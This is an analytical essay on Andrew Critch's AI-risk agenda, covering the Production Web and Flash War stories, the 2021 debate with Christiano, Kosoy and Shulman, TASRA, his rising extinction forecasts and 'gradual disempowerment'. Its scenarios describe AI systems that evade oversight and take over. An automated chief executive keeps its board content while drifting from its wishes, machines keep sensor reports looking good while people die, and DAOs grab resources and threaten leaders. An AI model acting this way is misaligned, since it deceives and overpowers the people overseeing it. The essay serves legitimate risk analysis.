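| 1c | Some banks automate to keep up. Governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries relax theirs or fall behind. |
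| 1d | Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), programs that make deals and earn money on their own, build the same kind of economy in little more than a year. |

In version 1d, a company releases free bargaining software to promote its digital currency. Within 150 days, DAOs have deals with almost every major company. The DAOs run anonymous news sites, give away houses and persuade the nuclear powers to disarm, sending armed drones to some of the leaders. Three DAOs then cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory produces five others a day until it runs out of materials. If none ever ran out, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days.

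In all four versions, competitive pressure to produce leads to more automation, then to less human control, and finally to extinction. Critch uses this as evidence that the process doesn't depend on particular agents. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because he wrote all four versions and gave them the same ending. The stories do show that changing which job is automated first, or whether banks adapt, would not obviously prevent extinction, but they don't show how likely extinction is.

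Critch applies the same method to war in a shorter story, Flash War. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if it detects an attack. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other, human officers have public orders to retaliate when the system reports an attack. In both versions, a malfunction kills everyone. Better detectors would make the accident less likely, but Critch points out that it is deadly only because each country uses threats to deter the other's threats.

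### When people could still stop it

Critch does not say in his post when the Production Web becomes prepotent, meaning that humans could not stop it even if they all agreed to. It clearly isn't prepotent at first, when boards still run the companies and people can switch off the software. In version 1c, governments later find that they could shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them. The web still isn't prepotent at that point, because people fighting a civil war have not all agreed to stop it. It meets the definition only at step 7, when humanity is united and still fails to stop it.

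For most of the web's history, then, people could stop the danger it poses but don't. ARCHES called AI that kills humanity in this way "extinctive" and set it aside. Christiano described a similar stage in his *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), posted a week after Critch's story. At that stage people still understand the automated economy well enough to shut it down, but no country will do so alone because it fears becoming militarily irrelevant. Over time the economy becomes too complicated for people to follow, so they judge it by sensors and audits that other machines maintain. Eventually machines take over the sensors, and the reports stay good while people die or lose all power.

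That December, on Filan's podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined humans delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees. He thought it would be too late by then to take the work back, because people would have no other way to get it done and the AI workforce would be powerful enough to stop them.

Critch says least about how the companies gain that kind of power. Being fast at business doesn't give a company the means to hold off an army. The DAOs at least commission well-defended sites before governments react, but Critch doesn't explain where the defences come from in the other versions. Dependence is easier to believe, because if automated companies grow everyone's food, shutting them down becomes unsafe well before it becomes impossible.

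### Ordinary misalignment?

In the comments, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that the stories describe misalignment in the usual sense, because the management assistants and DAOs do not serve the goals of their own users and owners. She thought a world with many AI systems might need extra research for other reasons. For example, systems that serve different people might ruin a shared resource, or safe systems might have to compete with unsafe ones. But she didn't think the stories illustrated these problems.

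Christiano pressed the same point. A company whose AI served its shareholders would also automate, trade quickly and invest heavily, so he asked when the company would start using its resources against those shareholders. In the story, somebody keeps the factories supplied with electricity while humans run out of oxygen, but he argued that an aligned system would work just as hard to secure oxygen for the humans.

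Critch answered with the example of an automated chief executive. At first it meets its board regularly, and the directors correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them. It may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the boards of all the other companies would stop doing this, but none manages to arrange a deal. Critch called this a bargaining failure and admitted he should have used the term in the stories.

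He named antitrust law as one obstacle to such a deal, since a pact among competitors to slow down could look like a cartel. This concern is in tension with Gilbert's view that the RAAP concept might justify new antitrust enforcement against AI firms.

Christiano replied that the automated chief executive is a central example of misalignment, because it keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting from what the board really wants. In his view, if a system behaves well only when someone can check, and understands that its actions will lead to its owners' deaths, alignment research has failed at its main task.

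Part of the disagreement was about the word "alignment". Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and thought it unsafe to round a number close to 1 up to 1, because 1 to the millionth power is still 1, but 0.9999 to the millionth power is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. This calculation assumes that small losses multiply a million times and nobody repairs them. If the board met after every thousand steps and repaired the damage, the figure would never fall below about 0.90, so the result depends on whether the board keeps meeting.

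Christiano accepted that alignment is a matter of degree, but he thought the systems in the story were very far from aligned because they knew they could do something much better for their owners and didn't care. Another commenter suggested that Critch and Christiano might be imagining different kinds of check-in. The system starts out only slightly misaligned, as Critch supposed, if a small team can do the check-in in a couple of days, but Christiano's description fits better if it takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system.

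One commenter offered a cleaner example in support of Critch's view. Two AI systems each give 90% of their weight to human values and 10% to controlling resources. Each has learned to play its best response to the other, and the only stable result is ruthless competition that makes the Earth uninhabitable, even though both systems are mostly aligned. The commenter doubted the example, though, because systems that bargain this badly would probably also be bad at acquiring resources.

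Kosoy and Christiano have the stronger argument about the Production Web as Critch wrote it. People die because machines let their owners suffocate, and Critch agreed to call the firms misaligned. Critch's example of an automated chief executive helps explain why owners might accept such machines. Shah, who summarised both men's stories for his Alignment Newsletter, concluded, and Critch agreed, that each story needs a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination, and would be much less plausible if either were missing.

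### How fast competition erodes human values

Critch also claimed more generally that actors who want only more resources tend to outcompete those who also want other things, such as good relationships with their children. Christiano answered that the actors who want only resources would win "very, very slowly". He estimated that if the average saving rate were 99% and one group saved only 95%, that group's share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

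The loss is smaller if growth is proportional to saving. While the economy grows by a factor of 10,000, the group's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900, so its share falls to about 69% of its starting value. The economy would have to grow about 28-million-fold before the share halved. Correcting the estimate helps Christiano's case, because a group can spend five times as much of its income as everyone else, keep most of its share and still become thousands of times richer.

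The example assumes that the group saves nearly everything. Christiano put the actual global saving rate at about 25%. If a small group kept to that rate while everyone else saved everything, its share would fall, by the same formula, to about a thousandth of the original after 10,000-fold growth. The group would be ten times as rich as before, but that might not help if the rest of the economy had ruined the air.

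Saving alone would thus erode human values slowly, as long as people invest heavily, property rights hold and someone protects the environment. Christiano thought competition was more likely to do harm through war or insecure property, and wanted to discuss treaties that might prevent that harm. He added that taxes usually move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than the small gap in his example would move in the opposite direction.

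Critch accepted that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years, when a small advantage might decide who gains control. In his example, two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture that cares more about efficient business emerges. It makes A more productive, and A begins to threaten B. The leaders of A can no longer suppress the subculture, so B allows one of its own. Each step is too small to prompt a meeting between the leaders.

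Christiano asked why the subculture would gain influence faster than people who value human flourishing but also invest in their future power. Critch replied that these people would often find it easiest to copy or invest in the subculture's methods. He added that the subculture's members could cooperate because they share simple values, drawing on a suggestion by Wei Dai, a writer on the forum, that groups with unified values may coordinate better than mixed ones.

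Christiano thought this was a different claim that didn't fit the story. The companies in the Production Web compete for profit, and an American widget maker that freely shared its methods with Chinese widget makers would lose out to one that sold them. He asked for a concrete form of cooperation that would let production-maximisers in both countries overwhelm their hosts, and why competition would favour it. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less. But companies that serve their shareholders could make the same deal, so the example doesn't explain why human values would lose. Critch planned to gather the confusions into a new post, but the exchange ended before he gave the mechanism Christiano had asked for.

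### Could the great powers stop the slide?

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies AI's long-term effects, doubted that governments would stand by. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined economic output of more than $40 trillion, and China more than $14 trillion. The AI and computing industries were even more concentrated in these countries. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

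If alignment worked well enough for each government to have AI advisers that would not lie about an approaching catastrophe, the advisers would warn leaders that it would kill them too. A handful of governments could then bargain, force their companies to comply and make large sacrifices while staying ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman expected their motives to be more like those for avoiding nuclear war than those for cutting carbon emissions. He acknowledged that the situation would change if AI let small countries or firms match the great powers before anyone could block them.

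Critch asked Shulman for a probability and offered his own. He put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures racing to the bottom this century, each giving up control over its technology until humans died out against their will. He put at most about a 3% chance on a unipolar takeover. Both estimates were much lower than they had been about three years earlier. He credited the drop to more open discussion of bad outcomes among computer scientists and to government pressure on technology companies.

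Critch did not derive these numbers from a model. The larger one does not distinguish his view from Shulman's, because Shulman also thought it quite possible that rogue AI would involve software from several companies or countries. Shulman expected good alignment to remove most of that risk. Critch's 10% covers both alignment failures that spread through competition and bargaining failures between aligned systems.

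Another commenter tried to write a Flash War in which alignment mostly works, making it the scenario in the exchange that depends least on machines turning against their owners. Leaders trust military AI systems that honestly try to help but are bad at bargaining. The systems recommend hair-trigger threats, a crisis sets them off, and the fighting moves too fast for anyone to intervene. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would hand over so much to such incompetent systems, since AI that powerful should be able to forecast the danger. The commenter was less sure, because leaders might assume that a system that excels at other tasks is also good at bargaining.

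### What to work on next

In an earlier comment, Critch had treated reliability as almost the only factor in companies' decisions to release a product. Christiano thought this conflicted with the Production Web, in which companies adopt less reliable systems because they are more capable. Critch clarified that he meant a minimum standard. He expected companies to wait until a system was reliable enough to give its owners a competitive advantage, which is a much lower standard than being safe for humanity. They did not settle the question of release dates, partly because confidentiality agreements cover much of the evidence.

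Christiano agreed that better coordination would help with almost any threat to humanity's survival, and that aligned systems aren't automatically good at bargaining. Critch agreed that better alignment would be an improvement if the release date stayed the same, and said he was not asking alignment researchers to quit. But he wanted the next newcomer who cared about extinction to study relations among many people and many AI systems, because companies already had reasons to fund alignment. Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment yet and that fields are hard to expand quickly, so early researchers could make a large difference.

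Kosoy thought AI might be able to do much of the work on cooperation, since people with aligned systems could ask them to design cooperative ones. Shulman had a similar doubt about multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several AI systems that interact. He thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among the humans developing the technology.

Critch ends his post by recommending that same field as a promising place for researchers worried about extinction to start learning. The advice fits the 6 out of 10 he gave the field for educational value in 2020, when he gave it 2 for helpfulness. In his reply to Kosoy he went further and listed it among the kinds of research needed in light of the stories, along with computational social choice, fairness and transparency. He expected most researchers worried about extinction to keep neglecting multi/multi delegation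 for at least another three to five years.

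## Critch's later revisions and what others took from the agenda

In 2021 Critch put at least a 10% chance on rival cultures racing each other to extinction this century. By October 2024 he thought all humans would probably be dead by 2050, most likely through a gradual handover of the economy to AI systems, including obedient ones. He still feared something like the Production Web, but he had a new explanation for why people would let it happen and a different plan for preventing it.

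### Useful products and obedient machines

Critch made his first new proposal, which concerned companies, in a 2022 post, *Tech company singularities and steering them to reduce x-risk*. He defined a "fully general" tech company as one that could lead almost any industry within about a year if its board and chief executive decided to. Companies might reach that point before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can, and Critch saw this as an opportunity to coordinate. He wanted scientists, regulators, investors and the public to shame companies for building flashy autonomous agents, so that the companies would stick to usable products such as DALL-E, which makes pictures from written descriptions.

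In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger asked why anyone would run the risks of prepotent AI when they could build beneficial AI that humans can still stop. The 2022 post proposed a campaign based on that question. But useful products can also lead to danger. The Production Web begins with management software that companies adopt because it works, and Critch acknowledged that his proposal would not make the world safe from scenarios of that kind. One commenter also doubted that tech companies would take over other industries directly. The commenter argued that a firm selling AI services to existing miners would beat one that tried to mine for itself, because miners already know how to negotiate permits with governments.

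Two years later, Critch (2024) returned to the question of which research helps in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*. In 2020 he had marked down preference learning because companies would use it to release powerful systems sooner. He now applied the same reasoning to all technical safety work. An obedient AI system can help its user build an unsafe one, and a truthful system can answer that user's questions. Interpretability, which he had scored 8 out of 10 for helpfulness, can speed up development and intensify races between developers. He did not revise the scores, but he now thought every field's helpfulness depended on who used its results. He also did not treat faster progress as always worse, because a long delay could let computing power build up for a later AGI to exploit all at once.

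The fact that people can misuse any technique doesn't show that a researcher must predict every use before choosing a field. If machines that obey nobody are a much bigger danger than machines that obey the wrong people, research on obedience does good on average even though some people will abuse it. Critch's conclusion depends on his view that obedient machines could still cause extinction, and he defended that view at length later in 2024.

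### TASRA: who is accountable?

Between those two posts, Critch wrote a new classification of risks with Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who founded CHAI. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) borrow fault tree analysis from safety engineering. They start with the event to avoid, harm to a whole society from AI, and ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the people who made the technology. Was one group mainly accountable for it? Did they expect it to have a major impact? Did they expect a substantial risk? Did they intend harm? Were they acting for a state?

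Each question has an answer in every case, so the list is exhaustive. Critch and Russell note that this alone is no great achievement, because sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also be exhaustive. They chose to sort by accountability because it shows where to look for new risks and which policies might work. They don't cite ARCHES, but their questions follow nearly the same order as the questions about developers in ARCHES.

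| ARCHES (2020) | Closest match in TASRA (2023) |
|---|---|
| Uncoordinated development | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Unrecognized prepotence | "Bigger than expected" |
| Unrecognized misalignment | "Worse than expected" |
| Involuntary deployment | No type of its own; accidental leaks count as "bigger than expected" |
| Voluntary deployment | Willful indifference, criminal weaponization or state weaponization |

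The largest change is that TASRA covers harms such as unemployment, discrimination and distrust, while ARCHES covered only extinction. In one story, employers use a free algorithm to predict whether a job applicant is likely to be arrested in the next year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm, so they investigate the unemployed more closely and make more arrests, which then seem to confirm the algorithm's predictions. Nobody in the story planned this, and the software is not especially powerful.

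The questions work less well when someone misuses a well-meant system. Critch and Russell's example of criminal weaponization is a delivery-drone algorithm that someone alters so the drones carry explosives. The original developers intended no harm, so the example fits its category only if the person who altered the algorithm counts as its creator.

Critch and Russell also retell the Production Web, with a less certain ending. People again find that they cannot stop the automated companies, yet the story closes with humanity deciding how to shut them down by force. At best, a shutdown brings decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. At worst, people fight a war with the companies or die before they can organise one. If a shutdown is possible at all, the web was extremely harmful to stop but never prepotent. Critch and Russell explain why stopping it would do so much harm by comparing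 people to ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else, and end up guarding the trees. This account of dependence is more believable than the well-defended factories of the 2021 version, because it does not require companies to defeat an army.

Critch and Russell look to food and drug regulation for remedies. They want companies to report their use of computing power, and at least one institution to watch how algorithms interact around the world. That institution would check whether humanity can still shut down or redirect the "algorithmic economy". This is close to the test for prepotence, although the word "prepotent" does not appear in TASRA.

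In 2021 Critch blamed the Production Web on a failure to bargain, and TASRA includes a small technical proposal for helping people bargain. In a video game, only Alice can see the goal and only Bob has a controller. An AI mediator, Medi, suggests messages that Alice can send without penalty, while the team loses points if she writes her own. A harder version would give Alice and Bob different goals and let Medi propose contracts. But Medi could get them to agree by offering something like a bet, with terms that both expect to profit from because they hold different beliefs. One of them will be wrong, so the easiest deal to reach may not be fair to both.

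### From 10% to 85%

ARCHES made no forecast of extinction. Critch has since given several, though they cover somewhat different events and periods.

| Date | Takeover or early loss of control | Gradual process with many actors | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | At most about 3%, this century | At least 10%, this century | Not given |
| May 2023 | 15–25% | About 50% | About 80% within 50 years |
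| October 2024 | About 35% | A further 50% | About 85% by 2050 |

In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), Critch wrote that Microsoft's behavior had led him to raise his estimate of the risk from a single out-of-control system above his earlier 10–15%, and he called for sanctions on the company for deploying AI recklessly. He still expected the greater danger to come years after developers had built systems that obeyed their users. He also repeated his 2020 view that unfairness, bias and unemployment matter for human survival because they weaken people's ability to work together.

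Critch gave humanity less than a 10% chance of surviving the next 50 years without a major international effort to regulate AI, and about 20% overall. Together, these figures imply at least an 11% chance of an adequate effort, even if such an effort would guarantee survival. When a reader asked whether he had a story in which humanity succeeds, Critch answered, "I do not". His best guess involved global limits on computing, with records and audits.

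The October 2024 numbers show why he was not working mainly on loss of control. If the early risk is 35%, humanity has a 65% chance of getting past it, and the later risk, a further 50% overall, makes up about 77% of those cases. If researchers removed the early risk and the later one stayed at 77%, the total would fall from 85% to 77%. Removing the later risk instead would bring it down to 35%. Critch gave no model behind these figures, so they are more useful for understanding his priorities than for defending them.

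### Healthcare against the machine economy

Critch set out the new plan in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He put an 80% chance on AGI arriving before the end of 2029. If people kept control of the first systems, he expected enough industries to be automated over the following decade for machines to run an economy without humans. He thought the last people would then die between 2040 and 2050 from pollution, exhausted resources, war or a combination of these.

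The Production Web had used competition to explain why people would allow this. Critch now gave another reason, "successionism", his term for accepting that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes. He expected 1–10% of people to tolerate the change and gain power from it until they too were dead. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he estimated that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, felt comfortable causing human extinction for the sake of other goals.

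In the 2021 debate, Kosoy and Christiano objected that the machines in the Production Web were plainly misaligned because they let their owners die. A successionist's machines, however, could be perfectly obedient, so Critch had found a version of the story that better alignment would not fix. But he had also moved towards a case that ARCHES set aside, in which humanity could prevent its extinction and chooses not to.

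Critch's remedy was to strengthen industries that serve people and are of no use to machines, such as healthcare, agriculture, education and entertainment. Companies in these industries need living customers, so they would lobby for policies that keep people alive. The Production Web, by contrast, grew from mining, construction and manufacturing firms trading with one another. Critch described the aim of his remedy as regulatory capture by humanity, acting as a special interest group.

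Critch chose to work in healthcare himself. His company collects patients' medical records, researches their questions and helps them prepare for appointments, using AI tools that it doesn't train on sensitive patient data. He continued to spend a day or more each week on the problem of controlling AI. To reduce the early risk, he favoured laws that would allow many uses of AI but strictly forbid fully automated AI research.

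In the most damaging reply, a commenter asked how people could keep control of the regulators without economic, political or military power. Critch answered that they couldn't, and that people must keep some power over machines almost by definition. He wanted to preserve the influence people already have as the final customers of healthcare. That is a reasonable place to start, but it assumes much of what the plan has to achieve. Patients influence a hospital because they or their governments can pay it, and they would lose that influence if machines took over the rest of the economy.

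Another commenter argued that machines can scale up so quickly that anything specific to humans will become too small to matter. Suppose an economy starts out split equally between a human-serving sector and a machine-serving sector. If the human-serving sector grows by 5% a year and the machine-serving sector doubles every year, the human-serving sector will make up about 0.16% of the economy after ten years. These growth rates are invented, but a lobby for humanity would struggle at anything like that size. Critch hoped that AI would make human-serving industries much richer over the next five years. But demand for healthcare depends on the number of patients, whereas a machine economy can keep creating its own customers.

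A third commenter questioned whether successionists would prevail. People who strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's wealth and political power, so the main difficulty may be getting them to agree that extinction is coming and what to do about it. AI could help them agree, and a gradual decline would give them years to use that help. Shulman had made much the same point about governments in 2021. Critch estimates that up to 10% of people would accept extinction, but this doesn't explain how they would defeat everyone else.

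### How people might lose the vote

Critch offered one possible explanation the following year in a paper with Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts ways of killing almost everyone by who, if anyone, intends to kill: states, institutions, individuals, AI itself or nobody. It excludes extinction through falling birth rates because that would be less abrupt.

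In their story where no one intends to kill everyone, people befriend humanoid robots and come to see owning them as slavery. More and more jurisdictions grant robots legal rights. Robots join the workforce as legal persons, win elections and eventually outnumber human voters. Landowners cover farms with solar panels because machines pay more for the land, and most people starve.

ARCHES had not explained how humans would lose the power to tax or regulate a machine economy. In this story, they lose it through legal means, which would require many countries to give voting rights to robots that can be manufactured without limit. Voters would have good reason to resist that, even if they thought robots deserved protection from cruelty.

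In the story about institutions, robotics companies own fleets of robots that mine materials and build more robots, and their staff grow more loyal to their employers than to their countries. After a clash over foreign spy drones, governments and companies go to war. One company vaccinates its employees and releases a pathogen, then fails to negotiate a peace before most people die. Unlike the automated firms of the Production Web, these companies have an obvious way to fight an army.

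### Gradual disempowerment

Krueger raised a similar concern with a different argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which he published in January 2025 with Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and three others. They argued that people influence large institutions partly because those institutions need them. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to carry it on. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Voting and consumer choice may also weaken. Losses in one area can spread to others, for example when automated firms use their wealth to influence politics and culture.

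Like Critch's Production Web, *Gradual Disempowerment* describes local decisions that add up to a loss of control. But Critch's story follows the economy until everyone dies, while *Gradual Disempowerment* gives culture and the state as much attention as the economy and treats a permanent loss of human influence as a catastrophe in itself. ARCHES had left such outcomes out. Krueger worked on both ARCHES and *Gradual Disempowerment*, but this doesn't show that the later argument grew out of the earlier one, so the two are better treated as parallel work.

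The main objection is again that people with aligned AI would see what was happening and use their remaining votes and property to stop it. The argument about institutions partly answers this objection, because a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes or labour can ignore their warnings. Some oil-rich states already depend little on taxing their citizens and give them little say. But others share the wealth widely, and established democracies such as Norway stayed democratic after they found oil. Losing economic bargaining power is therefore dangerous, but it does not determine whether people keep political power.

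In a talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger argued more broadly against relying on alignment. He said that aligning systems with their developers could concentrate power in very few hands, while aligning them with their users could produce something like anarchy. He also described a "ditch of danger": nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, but as alignment improves, the system becomes useful enough to sell before it becomes trustworthy. This matches Critch's view that companies wait to deploy a product only until it gives its owners an advantage.

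Krueger called existential risk an externality, a harm that falls mostly on people other than those who cause it. He imagined earning a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that chance amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, nearly all among people who would receive none of the money.

By 2026 Krueger had founded a nonprofit, Evitable, and was campaigning in public. He told the podcast For Humanity that research alone would not be enough and that there were less than five years left to change course. Although he had helped write a long list of technical projects for AI researchers in 2020, he now saw the danger as largely a matter of governance and public awareness.

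### What spread and what did not

The first readers of ARCHES were people who already worked on alignment. Shah featured it in issue 103 of his Alignment Newsletter in June 2020, and the AI Alignment Podcast interviewed Critch at length that September. Campbell recommended his definitions of safety, ethics and existential safety in *Andrew Critch on Ai Existential Safety*. In 2022, DeepMind's alignment team included the 2021 stories in its *Threat Model Literature Review* as a case in which catastrophe comes from the interaction of many systems.

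TASRA has had a wider official readership. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database built from existing classifications of AI risk, uses it as a source, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites it. These citations show that people who compile evidence for policymakers know Critch and Russell's work, but they don't show that those people adopted its categories.

Research on interactions among AI systems grew alongside the agenda. Six months after ARCHES, Allan Dafoe and colleagues published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which set out research on how AI systems could understand one another, communicate, make commitments and build institutions. The Cooperative AI Foundation later organised *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), after discussions with the body that became the UK AI Security Institute. The 2025 paper distinguishes failures to coordinate, conflict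 between systems, and collusion against people's interests. Collusion would make it harder for a single stakeholder to control several systems, a task for which ARCHES had listed no research directions. Both papers developed in parallel with the agenda and are not clear evidence of its influence.

The term "existential safety" is now used more widely. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, grades AI companies on it in its AI Safety Index. "Multi/multi delegation" appears again in TASRA but has remained mostly Critch's own term. Slow loss of control is now usually called "gradual disempowerment". Critch and Tsimerman use that term, and *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites the paper that introduced it.

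"Prepotent" did not catch on, and Critch used it in neither TASRA nor his 2023 priorities, where he wrote of AGI and out-of-control systems instead. Those terms are more familiar, but they lack the test that made prepotence useful, which is whether people could still stop a system if they all agreed to. That test matters for the healthtech plan because lobbying for humanity can work only while people could still stop the system.
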